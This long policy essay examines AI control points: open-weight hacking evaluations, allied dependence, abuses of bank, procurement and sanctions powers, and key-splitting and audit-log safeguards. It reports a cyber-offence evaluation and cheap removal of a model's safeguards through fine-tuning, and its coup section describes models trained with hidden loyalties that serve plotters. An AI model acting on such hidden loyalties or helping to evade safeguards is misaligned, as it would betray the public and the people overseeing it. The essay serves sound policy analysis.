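The most careful public test of an open model's hacking ability came out on 23 July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave the model two kinds of task (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, into working attacks. The score reflects how far the model gets with each of 41 flaws, from crashing the program to running any code an attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open model. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the strongest closed models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

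The other task was a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all the steps in one attempt out of ten. The two most reliable closed models completed them in six and seven.

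One success in ten attempts is thin evidence, since the true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network was also an easy target because the testers had already given the model access, nobody was defending the machines, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers ran the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison shows what those models can do without those safeguards, not what a paying customer would get. UK AISI / CAISI also had to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin of error.

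A low success rate is less reassuring when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt on the same network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so ten would cost about $460. Failed attempts against a real company might alert somebody, but the test couldn't measure that.

### What a few months are worth

Control over hosted models therefore delays access to any particular ability by perhaps three to seven months. The holder gets another delay with each new model, as long as it stays ahead.

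Defenders can find many flaws in that time. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 in important software while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have installed the repair. In an Epoch AI test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from repairs that Firefox's developers had written but users hadn't yet received.

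In June 2026, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* declared the restriction pointless. That looks premature, since the best open model still scored slightly below Mythos Preview in October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) makes a different case against the restriction. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A rush of serious flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert, who doesn't claim to be a security expert, mostly stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and now thinks "fine" understates the expense and hard work ahead. A quiet month is also weak evidence, because attackers need time to build something around a new tool.

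The delay matters much less to users who don't need the newest model. The hotel manager could still order pumps with last spring's model. A good open model gives such users a substitute, so the holder can demand less of them. But the holder keeps most of its power over people who need the latest abilities, such as a team defending a power grid against attackers who already have them.

The gap may not stay this small. That depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to give away models that are very expensive to train. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that Beijing could restrict future releases, for instance if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

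### What allied governments can do

After the June shutdown, President Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

A less alarming reading is that Europeans were bystanders in a security dispute between an American company and its own government. Washington wanted Anthropic to repair a safeguard and asked European governments for nothing, and Americans lost access to the models too.

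That is probably right about the motive, at least on the published evidence, but Macron's complaint doesn't depend on the motive. A hospital in Lyon loses the same service whether the US government is angry with France or has forgotten about it, and the exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations first. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey accept that June may turn out to be an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a power once they have seen it work.

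Training its own frontier models is very expensive for a country. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are credibly on the way to doing so independently. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even five would together hold fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

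A country can spend heavily on AI and still depend on foreign suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still uses American chips and had to accept American export conditions and limits on working with China. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security have a foreign partner, usually an American one.

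Running somebody else's model domestically is much cheaper. A government can build a computing centre to run open-weight or licensed models for ministries and essential services at a cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million more, and a staff able to test models independently costs tens of millions a year.

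Woodward and Rogoyski combine these in a layered strategy. An important organisation would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback on machines in its own country. It would practise switching over, so that a repeat of June's events would leave it with a worse model rather than none. Governments would pool computing with their neighbours, train specialists, and negotiate for published criteria, advance warning and exceptions for allies. They would also keep spending on basic security, since most successful attacks still exploit weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

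Woodward and Rogoyski want the fallback's weights stored locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as a hosted service. This is plausible. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies, and Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a joint statement two days later. They argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

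The local fallback looks like the strongest part of the strategy. It still runs on imported chips, but these keep working after a dispute unless they have the expiring licences described earlier. The negotiated guarantee is weaker because it is a promise from the same government whose behaviour is the concern. Using a supplier from each of the only two producer countries, the United States and China, may be impossible for a country that has promised the United States to limit its dealings with China.

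### The satellites Europe built anyway

Allies have been through something similar with satellite navigation. A GPS receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites, and a timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 30 metres. From 1990 the US military deliberately added timing errors to the civilian signal, which could make a position wrong by up to 100 metres. Its own receivers had keys that removed the errors.

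Other parts of the American government undermined the scheme. The Coast Guard used receivers at known points on the shore to measure the error and broadcast a correction to passing ships. President Clinton turned the degradation off in May 2000, though the United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. In 2007 it announced that its next satellites wouldn't be able to degrade the signal this way.

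By then Europe had committed itself to Galileo, which began offering services in 2016, and China was building BeiDou, which covered the whole world by 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of these systems and Russia's revival of its own at tens of billions of dollars. They think the mere possibility of being denied GPS was enough to prompt this spending, even by allies. But Europe also wanted the jobs, the prestige and the commercial market, so fear of Washington doesn't fully explain Galileo.

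To a worried ally, a hosted model resembles GPS because the user has only a receiver or an account, and another country can cut off the service. The Americans hoped that promising not to degrade the GPS signal would reassure Europe more than it did, and they removed the degradation feature from the hardware too late to change Europe's mind about building its own system.

The comparison with Galileo fails because an AI model is harder for an ally to build and keep current than a satellite navigation system. Galileo took about fourteen years from approval to its first services. The wait was tolerable because a position accurate to a few metres is as useful now as it was then, but a model that arrived fourteen years late would be obsolete. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so a country that caught up once would have to pay several times as much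 to do it again a year later. Europe also has to import its AI chips, whereas it could build most of its satellites itself.

### The encryption that got out

The United States used to treat strong encryption as a munition, and the export licences described earlier led companies to make weaker versions of their products for foreigners. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in America and, in effect, 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student tried enough of them to break a key in eight days.

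Meanwhile, Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon turned up overseas. PGP's supporters later printed its source code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, then took the books to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer. By 2000 the government had dismantled most of the controls.

In 2015 researchers discovered that many web servers still accepted the weak encryption keys once required for exported software, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. A control intended to keep foreigners' messages readable was still weakening security for users at home and abroad fifteen years after it stopped serving any purpose.

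Open weights have a lot in common with the encryption software PGP. Anyone can copy either for almost nothing, and a ban on either mainly affects people who obey the law. If only these similarities mattered, controls on open models would be hopeless.

Unlike PGP, however, Kimi K3 can't run on an ordinary home computer. A frontier model also needs a data centre, whereas encryption needed a few good mathematicians. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. Controls on chips can therefore limit how many people run a powerful open model and how many copies each person runs, which controls on encryption could not do for encryption software.

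This advantage shrinks over time too. Better methods halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability roughly every eight months. If the hardware needed to run a model shrank at the same rate, one that needs 64 chips today would fit on a single chip after six halvings, or four years. This is only a rough guess, because training and running a model are different problems, but it suggests that controlling chips can limit the spread of a given ability for years, while controlling hosted access limits it for months.

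### Whether to restrict open weights

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restrictions on open weights could make the world less safe. Only 39 countries host public cloud centres, and 30 of them offer AI chips. A ministry in a country without such a centre can run a small open model on its own servers or send its data abroad. If it could no longer use open models, it would depend more on foreign clouds, or turn to informal channels and providers with less oversight.

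The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Gomes points to chip smuggling and to a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or knew that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. This shows that people get round bans, but not that they then do more harm than they would have done with unrestricted weights. Gomes also notes that researchers stripped the safeguards from one of OpenAI's hosted models for less than $0.20, using the company's own service for customising models. That is a weakness, but OpenAI could close the account or change the service afterwards, whereas nobody can cut off access to a model that has been downloaded.

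Gomes would rather let the weights circulate and put the checks into the chips that run them, with an international body to supervise. This proposal depends on the flexible hardware guarantees described earlier, which engineers have yet to build.

The case for containment is that a withheld model can still be released later, but a published one can't be recalled. How much that matters depends on the danger. With software flaws, a few months' delay is useful because people can repair the software before an open version arrives. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, there may be no fix to distribute in that time, so the argument for never publishing it is much stronger than for a model that is good at finding bugs.

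The US government can't make that decision for everyone. An American ban on using Kimi K3 would stop law-abiding security teams in the US from using it, but not criminals in other countries. To contain a dangerous ability, a rule would have to apply before a model is published and bind Moonshot and Z.ai as well as Amazon, so it would need the Chinese government's agreement.

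## How control points are abused and captured

A rule strong enough to stop a company from publishing a dangerous model would also let somebody block a harmless one. Officials have pressured banks to drop lawful customers, companies have cut off rivals, and spies have gained access to systems built for the police. Many of the best-documented cases come from banking and telephones, which have had control points for much longer than AI has.

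### Pressing banks to drop lawful customers

In 2013 the US Justice Department started Operation Choke Point, an investigation into companies that fraudulently took money from people's bank accounts. Catching these companies one at a time was slow because a fraudster could close one and quickly open another. Prosecutors therefore investigated the banks and payment processors that let such companies collect money, and sent them more than 50 subpoenas. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored obvious signs of fraud.

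Critics accused officials of putting the same pressure on businesses that had broken no law. In 2011 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had published a list of about 30 kinds of merchant that it associated with high risk. The list included Ponzi schemes alongside payday lenders, tobacco sellers and gun shops. If a gun shop's account earned a bank a few hundred dollars a year and answering a subpoena would cost tens of thousands, the bank had a financial reason to close the account without any official ordering it to.

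Official reviews disagreed about how deliberate this was. Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee concluded in 2014 that the Justice Department had set out to choke off lawful companies, above all payday lenders. The department's own ethics office found no misconduct in 2015, though it noted that some of the lawyers seemed to disapprove of online payday lending. The FDIC's inspector general reported the same year that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation, but its list had given the impression that it wanted banks to drop those customers. The most damaging official finding came on a separate matter in 2016, when the inspector general described how FDIC staff had pushed three banks to stop making legal loans against customers' tax refunds, and how an FDIC lawyer had threatened the banks abusively.

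The FDIC withdrew its list in July 2014, after complaints from Congress, and in 2017 the Justice Department said the operation was over and would not return. Payday lenders sued in 2014 and settled in 2019, when the FDIC stated that such pressure on banks had no place at the agency. Nobody knows how many accounts banks closed under this pressure, because they seldom have to give their reasons. A regulator could get much the same result with AI by sending cloud companies a list of "high-risk" customers.

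The Supreme Court set a limit on this kind of pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, then New York's financial regulator, of trying to silence it through its insurers. Some of them had sold NRA members policies that broke New York insurance law, so she could credibly threaten to penalise them. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives of the Lloyd's insurance market in 2018 that she would overlook other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and urge companies to avoid it, but they can't threaten those companies to punish the group's views.

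The NRA itself gained little from the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling. In July 2025 an appeals court dismissed its claim against Vullo because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable. Later targets should benefit more, since officials can no longer plead that the law was unclear.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

A federal judge relied on *Vullo* in 2026, after the Pentagon had used its buying power against Anthropic. The armed forces had used the company's Claude models under terms that forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted Anthropic to allow every lawful use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that on 24 February he gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply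 chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the military without restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Hegseth's ban resembled the secondary sanctions that threaten a foreign bank with the loss of its dollar account, except that the target and most of the companies under pressure were American.

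The Pentagon argues that an army can't depend on a supplier that reserves a say in how it fights. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, warned in a memo that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned one military use of the model, which according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) was the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise officials and decline their business, but argues that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty.

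Anthropic answered that its limits existed only in writing. It said it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and couldn't change or shut down a model already running on military systems. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, though the Pentagon could still choose a different vendor. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a running system, and argued instead that it might tamper with a future version. Lin doubted that officials had ever feared sabotage. Hegseth had been ready to declare the same company essential to national security, and the day after the formal designation Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in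 public, had skipped required procedures, and had no legal power to order the boycott.

But Hegseth had also used a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations made under it. On 25 September that court upheld the designation two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude to refuse national-security work.

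The two rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. Lin applied one that covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers manipulation by any person. The majority decided that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this reading turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce contractors. Judge Henderson made a similar point in dissent. Bot Mutiny reports that she expected Anthropic's replacement to face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being officially labeled a security threat. The courts also disagreed about motive. The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety.

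On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

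Lin limited the damage on 26 March with a temporary order suspending the boycott, which had lasted four weeks. More than a hundred business customers had already contacted Anthropic in alarm. The appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems.

The Pentagon was entitled to drop a supplier whose terms it disliked. It didn't need to forbid Boeing from buying Claude for its payroll department, and the boycott is hard to explain except as punishment. The appeals court's ruling should worry anyone who hopes good drafting will limit how a control is used. Congress had put safeguards into the 2018 law, including advance notice to the supplier. The court treated the missing notice as harmless because Anthropic got a hearing afterwards, and it accepted that dropping Claude entirely was simpler than examining each use.

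### The prosecutor's email account

A government can also reach people abroad through companies at home. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The sanctions forbid American companies to provide him with services. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider, and that his British bank accounts were blocked.

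Many Europeans concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court's services, which Microsoft denies. It says it never stopped serving the ICC and was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the court's sanctioned official. Nobody seems to dispute that Khan lost the account, but Microsoft hasn't explained who decided to disconnect it or exactly how, so the claim that Microsoft acted alone remains unproven.

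The effects on some of the court's judges are clearer. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eleven ICC judges and prosecutors. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge among them, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Neither man could regain access by using these services more safely. The sanctions were meant to change what the court did, so they count as coercion under the test of what would restore access.

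The court kept working because the sanctions named individuals rather than the institution. In 2025 the court paid staff salaries months ahead in case the United States sanctioned all of it, and decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. A judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the sanctions against two American human-rights advocates who wanted to work with Khan, but the ruling did not protect Khan himself. A court that relied on a hosted American model to search its evidence could lose access to the model just as it could lose an email account, and the disruption would be far greater.

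### Companies and their rivals

Model developers have already cut off competitors. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to Claude models held by Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. That August it ended OpenAI's access, except for safety testing, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. In both cases Anthropic gave commercial reasons and did not claim that the customer was dangerous.

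The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 handled suspected distillation, the practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's answers, in June 2026. The service passed these requests to an older model without telling users, although it did tell them when it rerouted other risky requests. Researchers objected that this misled users and hampered open-source work, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible within two days of release. Distillation can spread dangerous abilities, but it also helps competitors catch up cheaply, so a developer has both safety and commercial reasons to block it, and outsiders can't easily tell which prevailed. The damage was small because researchers learned of the hidden switch at once and Anthropic cared what they thought.

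In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users, a privacy measure that many people welcomed. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over how it implemented the measure. The authority did not object to the aim, but it found that other companies often had to ask for consent twice while Apple treated its own apps more leniently, and that small publishers suffered most.

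Similar abuse in chips and cloud services is still conjecture. Nvidia's location tool could show it which customers were expanding and where, and some of those customers also design their own chips. A cloud company that counted computing operations for a safety regulator would learn roughly how large a model a rival was training on its servers, and when the training would finish. It could also use security as a pretext to delay the job. The head of Groq, a rival chipmaker, said in 2024 that customers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if they also bought elsewhere. Nvidia denied doing this, and no authority has publicly established that it did. Such suspicions are a reason to worry about who runs a control, but they are not evidence of abuse.

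Incumbents can also shape the rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, chiefly to keep newcomers out. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and *Time* reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied to lighten the European Union's AI rules. The company may have been trying to burden competitors while escaping burdens itself, or it may equally have believed that the European rules covered the wrong systems.

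The effect on competitors is easier to measure than the motive. Suppose a compulsory security review costs $5 million for each model. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on a review, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Large firms can gain a similar advantage without any lobbying. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers had become 17 per cent more concentrated because sites tended to keep the biggest, such as Google. Most of the change faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

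Rasser wants a federal agency to review frontier models and suggests that its approval could become a selling point, as the US government's security certificate for cloud services has. That may well be true, but a more valuable certificate also does more harm to companies that can't afford the review.

### Intruders in the wiretap system

In 2005 American officials extended CALEA, the 1994 law that keeps telephone networks tappable, to broadband and internet telephony. Security engineers have long objected that access built for the police can be used by anyone who obtains it, whatever their motives.

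From around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics until March 2005, intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network. The targets included the prime minister, several ministers and an employee of the American embassy. The intruders used an interception function that the equipment's maker, Ericsson, had included because many countries require one. Vodafone had not bought the companion software for managing lawful wiretaps, so it had no proper record of what the function was doing.

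Vodafone discovered the taps only after a fault elsewhere led engineers to look. It removed the intruders' software within days, which ended the eavesdropping but also warned the intruders and destroyed evidence. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million in 2006. Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant in 2015 for a former American official, but nobody has publicly stood trial. The case shows that an access function can be dangerous even when it isn't being used for its proper purpose, because nobody is watching it.

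Twenty years later, a group that US officials call Salt Typhoon and link to the Chinese state got into at least nine American telecoms companies. China denies involvement. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, listened to a small number of people in politics and government, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The surveillance information may have been especially valuable, because a foreign service that knows whom the FBI is watching can warn its agents.

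CALEA caused only part of the damage. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment involved, found that the hackers had mostly got in with stolen login details. They could have taken the call records from a network with no wiretap system, but the mandated system also gave them a collection of secrets that would otherwise have been scattered or not have existed. American officials responded by recommending end-to-end encrypted messaging, which neither a telephone company nor an intruder in its network can read. The US telecoms regulator ruled in January 2025 that CALEA already required companies to secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling in November, after a change of administration.

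An inspection system for AI would hold similarly valuable information for intruders. Investigators' requests would reveal which customers they suspected, and stored conversations could contain trade secrets and medical histories. If the system could also suspend accounts, an intruder might shut down a hospital's software as well as read its files. A control that can only stop a service would give an intruder no secrets, but it could still be used for severe sabotage.

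### Seizing power with fewer people

The worst person to hold a control point would be someone trying to overthrow a government, or an elected leader trying to stay in office illegally. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make it much easier to seize or keep power in these ways. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight and officials to administer, and those people can refuse. If AI systems did that work, a small group could take or hold power without their cooperation.

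Each extra participant makes a plot more likely to be exposed. If everyone in a conspiracy independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot that needs ten people stays secret about 90 per cent of the time, while one that needs a thousand stays secret about once in 23,000 attempts. Real conspirators influence one another, so these numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but replacing most of the thousand with obedient software would help the plotters. Reluctant participants can also hinder a plot without exposing it. When President Yoon of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers sent to parliament acted half-heartedly, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

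Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI adds to the danger. A leader could build an AI workforce openly loyal to him. An insider could train systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass from one generation of models to the next and into the systems the army bought. Or a few people at a company or in a government could have sole access to AI far better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

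An independent control point could reduce all three risks. Inspectors could test models for hidden loyalties before an army installed them. Usage records that a company's executives couldn't edit might reveal that one of them had used thousands of copies of a model in a political plot. A rule that gave parliament, the courts and rival agencies access to the same models would prevent any one group from monopolizing them.

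If plotters captured the same control point, they could suspend the opposition's accounts, leave their own running and describe the difference as a security measure. They could use logs meant to expose a conspiracy to identify the people organising against it. If soldiers and civil servants had come to depend on hosted models, the plotters could cut off access for those who resisted, and might not need to persuade or arrest them. If a single office had power over every vendor, the plotters would need to capture only that office instead of a dozen companies.

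The effect therefore depends mainly on whom the holder answers to. A gate that the president controls could restrain a company's chief executive, but would do little to restrain the president. A company's own limits are more likely to restrain the president than its chief executive. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans had some of the value of a soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd. Hegseth had a democratic argument against it, since voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The restriction was weak protection against a coup because it existed only in writing.

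This argument concerns AI systems that are more capable and more trusted than today's. Nobody has carried out a coup with AI, and the three routes are reasoned possibilities, with no estimate of how often they would occur. They are still a reason to be careful now, because a government that wanted to abuse a control point could take over an existing one much more easily than it could build its own during a crisis.

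### The power that exists anyway

Rasser argues that refusing to build oversight chokepoints because of these cases would leave the power in place without any rules. Rasser considers the June 2026 shutdown, which followed a rival company's private report, a better example of capture than anything an agency with proper safeguards is likely to produce.

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without a law written for AI, the government can act against a developer only by stretching export controls and supply chain designations to fit. R Street, a think tank much more suspicious of regulation, adds that once officials have used an export order this way, any later administration can do the same to a company it finds inconvenient. Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case,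 also wants Congress to set standards and a process. He notes that only days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

The reply is right that Washington already has the power. Every abuse by officials described here relied on a subpoena, an insurance penalty, a procurement law or a sanctions list. These powers all existed before anyone designed an AI control, so refusing to build an oversight chokepoint would not have prevented any of the abuses.

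Rasser goes too far, though, in claiming that a statutory agency carries strictly less risk of capture than the present system. An improvised power is legally shaky, and officials who use it can expect lawsuits and embarrassment, which probably makes them use it less. An agency with a budget and clear authority could act every week. Congress designed the 2018 procurement law for a specific danger and included a procedure for using it, but officials still used it against an American company over a contract dispute. The Stimson Center would put less effort into restricting access and more into repairing vulnerable software. That approach creates no new control point to abuse, but it can't help with dangers that have no repair.

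Even if Congress created a careful review process, a president who disliked the reviewers' answer could use export orders or supply chain designations instead, unless Congress also restricted those powers. Rasser proposes a purpose-built emergency power but doesn't propose restricting the older ones.

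## Rules and engineering that limit the holder

A control point is harder to capture when no single person can operate it. Banks have long used vaults that need two keys for this reason. Engineers can build the same limit into a digital command, and the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system has used a version of it since 2010.

### Splitting the key

If AI chips, or the servers behind a hosted model, obey a shutdown command only when it carries a valid digital signature, anyone with the private key can shut them down. Threshold signing divides the key into n shares and gives each to a different person. Any k of these people can sign a command together, but fewer than k can't.

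A key can be split among several holders with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If any two holders should be able to recover it, the key is the height at which a sloping line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Two points are enough to find the line and the key, but a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. If three holders should be required, a parabola replaces the line. Later schemes let each holder sign with a share and then combine the results, so the whole key never has to exist in one place where somebody could steal it.

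Say five people hold shares, any three can sign, and each has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. There are ten ways to pick three corrupt holders out of five, five ways to pick four and one way to pick all five, so

P(3 or more corrupt) = 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

With a single keyholder the figure would be 0.1, more than ten times as high.

The holders also have to be reachable in a real emergency. If each has a 0.1 chance of being ill or out of contact, the group can't sign when three or more are missing, and the sum is the same, about 0.009. Requiring more signatures makes abuse less likely but makes it harder to act at all:

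| Signatures needed, out of 5 | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to sign | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Corrupt holders can also do harm by refusing to sign. If a developer bribed three of the five, it could block a shutdown that everyone else thought was justified.

These figures depend heavily on the keyholders being independent. Suppose each still has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, but about half of that comes from a 0.05 chance that one government puts irresistible pressure on all five at once. The chance that three or more are corrupt then rises to about 0.05, six times the earlier figure. Recruiting more keyholders wouldn't lower it if the same government could pressure them too.

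In a three-of-five scheme, no government should be able to compel three of the holders. The Clipper chip's designers split its keys between two agencies, but both were part of the same executive branch. A holder's location is a poor guide to which governments can compel it. SWIFT is a Belgian company, but it gave in to American pressure over Iran in 2018. A keyholder in Zurich whose employer needs American chips or a dollar account may be no more independent than one in Washington.

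A signature also restrains the holder only if the machines check for it. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick got two models shut down by sending a letter, and no cryptography would have stopped Anthropic's staff from obeying it. Threshold signing is better suited to controls built into hardware, such as expiring chip licences. Splitting a key among several people could also protect stored records. If a vendor encrypted old conversations so that three of five keyholders had to agree before anyone could read one, an official who seized the servers could not read them.

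### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

Splitting a key doesn't tell outsiders what the holders have done with it. Web engineers dealt with a similar problem after an intruder broke into DigiNotar in 2011. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. The intruder made a false certificate for Google, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of around 300,000 people, most of them in Iran. Google learned of the certificate only after weeks of use.

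Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which became a published internet specification in 2013. A company that issues certificates submits each one to public logs and gets signed receipts back. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that lack these receipts. A dishonest or hacked issuer can still make a false certificate for Google, but Chrome will reject it unless the issuer submits it to the public logs, where Google can see it.

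Each log is a structure called a Merkle tree. Software reduces every certificate to a short fingerprint, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeating this until a single fingerprint remains. Altering any certificate would change that last fingerprint, so anyone who had kept an earlier copy of it could detect that the log's operator had changed past entries. Proving that a particular certificate is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 fingerprints. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so the people monitoring it need to compare what they see.

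In 2015 Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had made a certificate for google.com without permission. After further problems emerged, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in 2018. The logs exposed the misconduct only after it happened, but Google was able to punish it. A public log of AI shutdowns would need a court or legislature willing to punish the misconduct it revealed.

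An AI vendor's system could refuse to carry out a government order until a digital fingerprint of its text was in a public log. The text could stay sealed for 90 days to protect an investigation, but officials couldn't rewrite their reasons later, because the new text wouldn't match the fingerprint. Outsiders could count the orders even while the texts were sealed. The log would miss informal pressure, however, such as when officials first pressed Anthropic by telephone.

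### The keys to the internet's root

The internet's address system starts from the root zone, a list of all top-level domains such as .com and .fr. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates it. Since 2010 a cryptographic key has let computers check that nobody has tampered with the list. ICANN keeps that key inside tamper-resistant devices in two secure buildings, one in California and one in Virginia.

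About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony to use the key. Each building has seven volunteer keyholders from the internet community, from many countries, and at least three must normally be present to unlock the smart cards that activate the device. Staff follow a published script and stream the whole ceremony so that the public has good reason to believe that nobody used the key for anything else.

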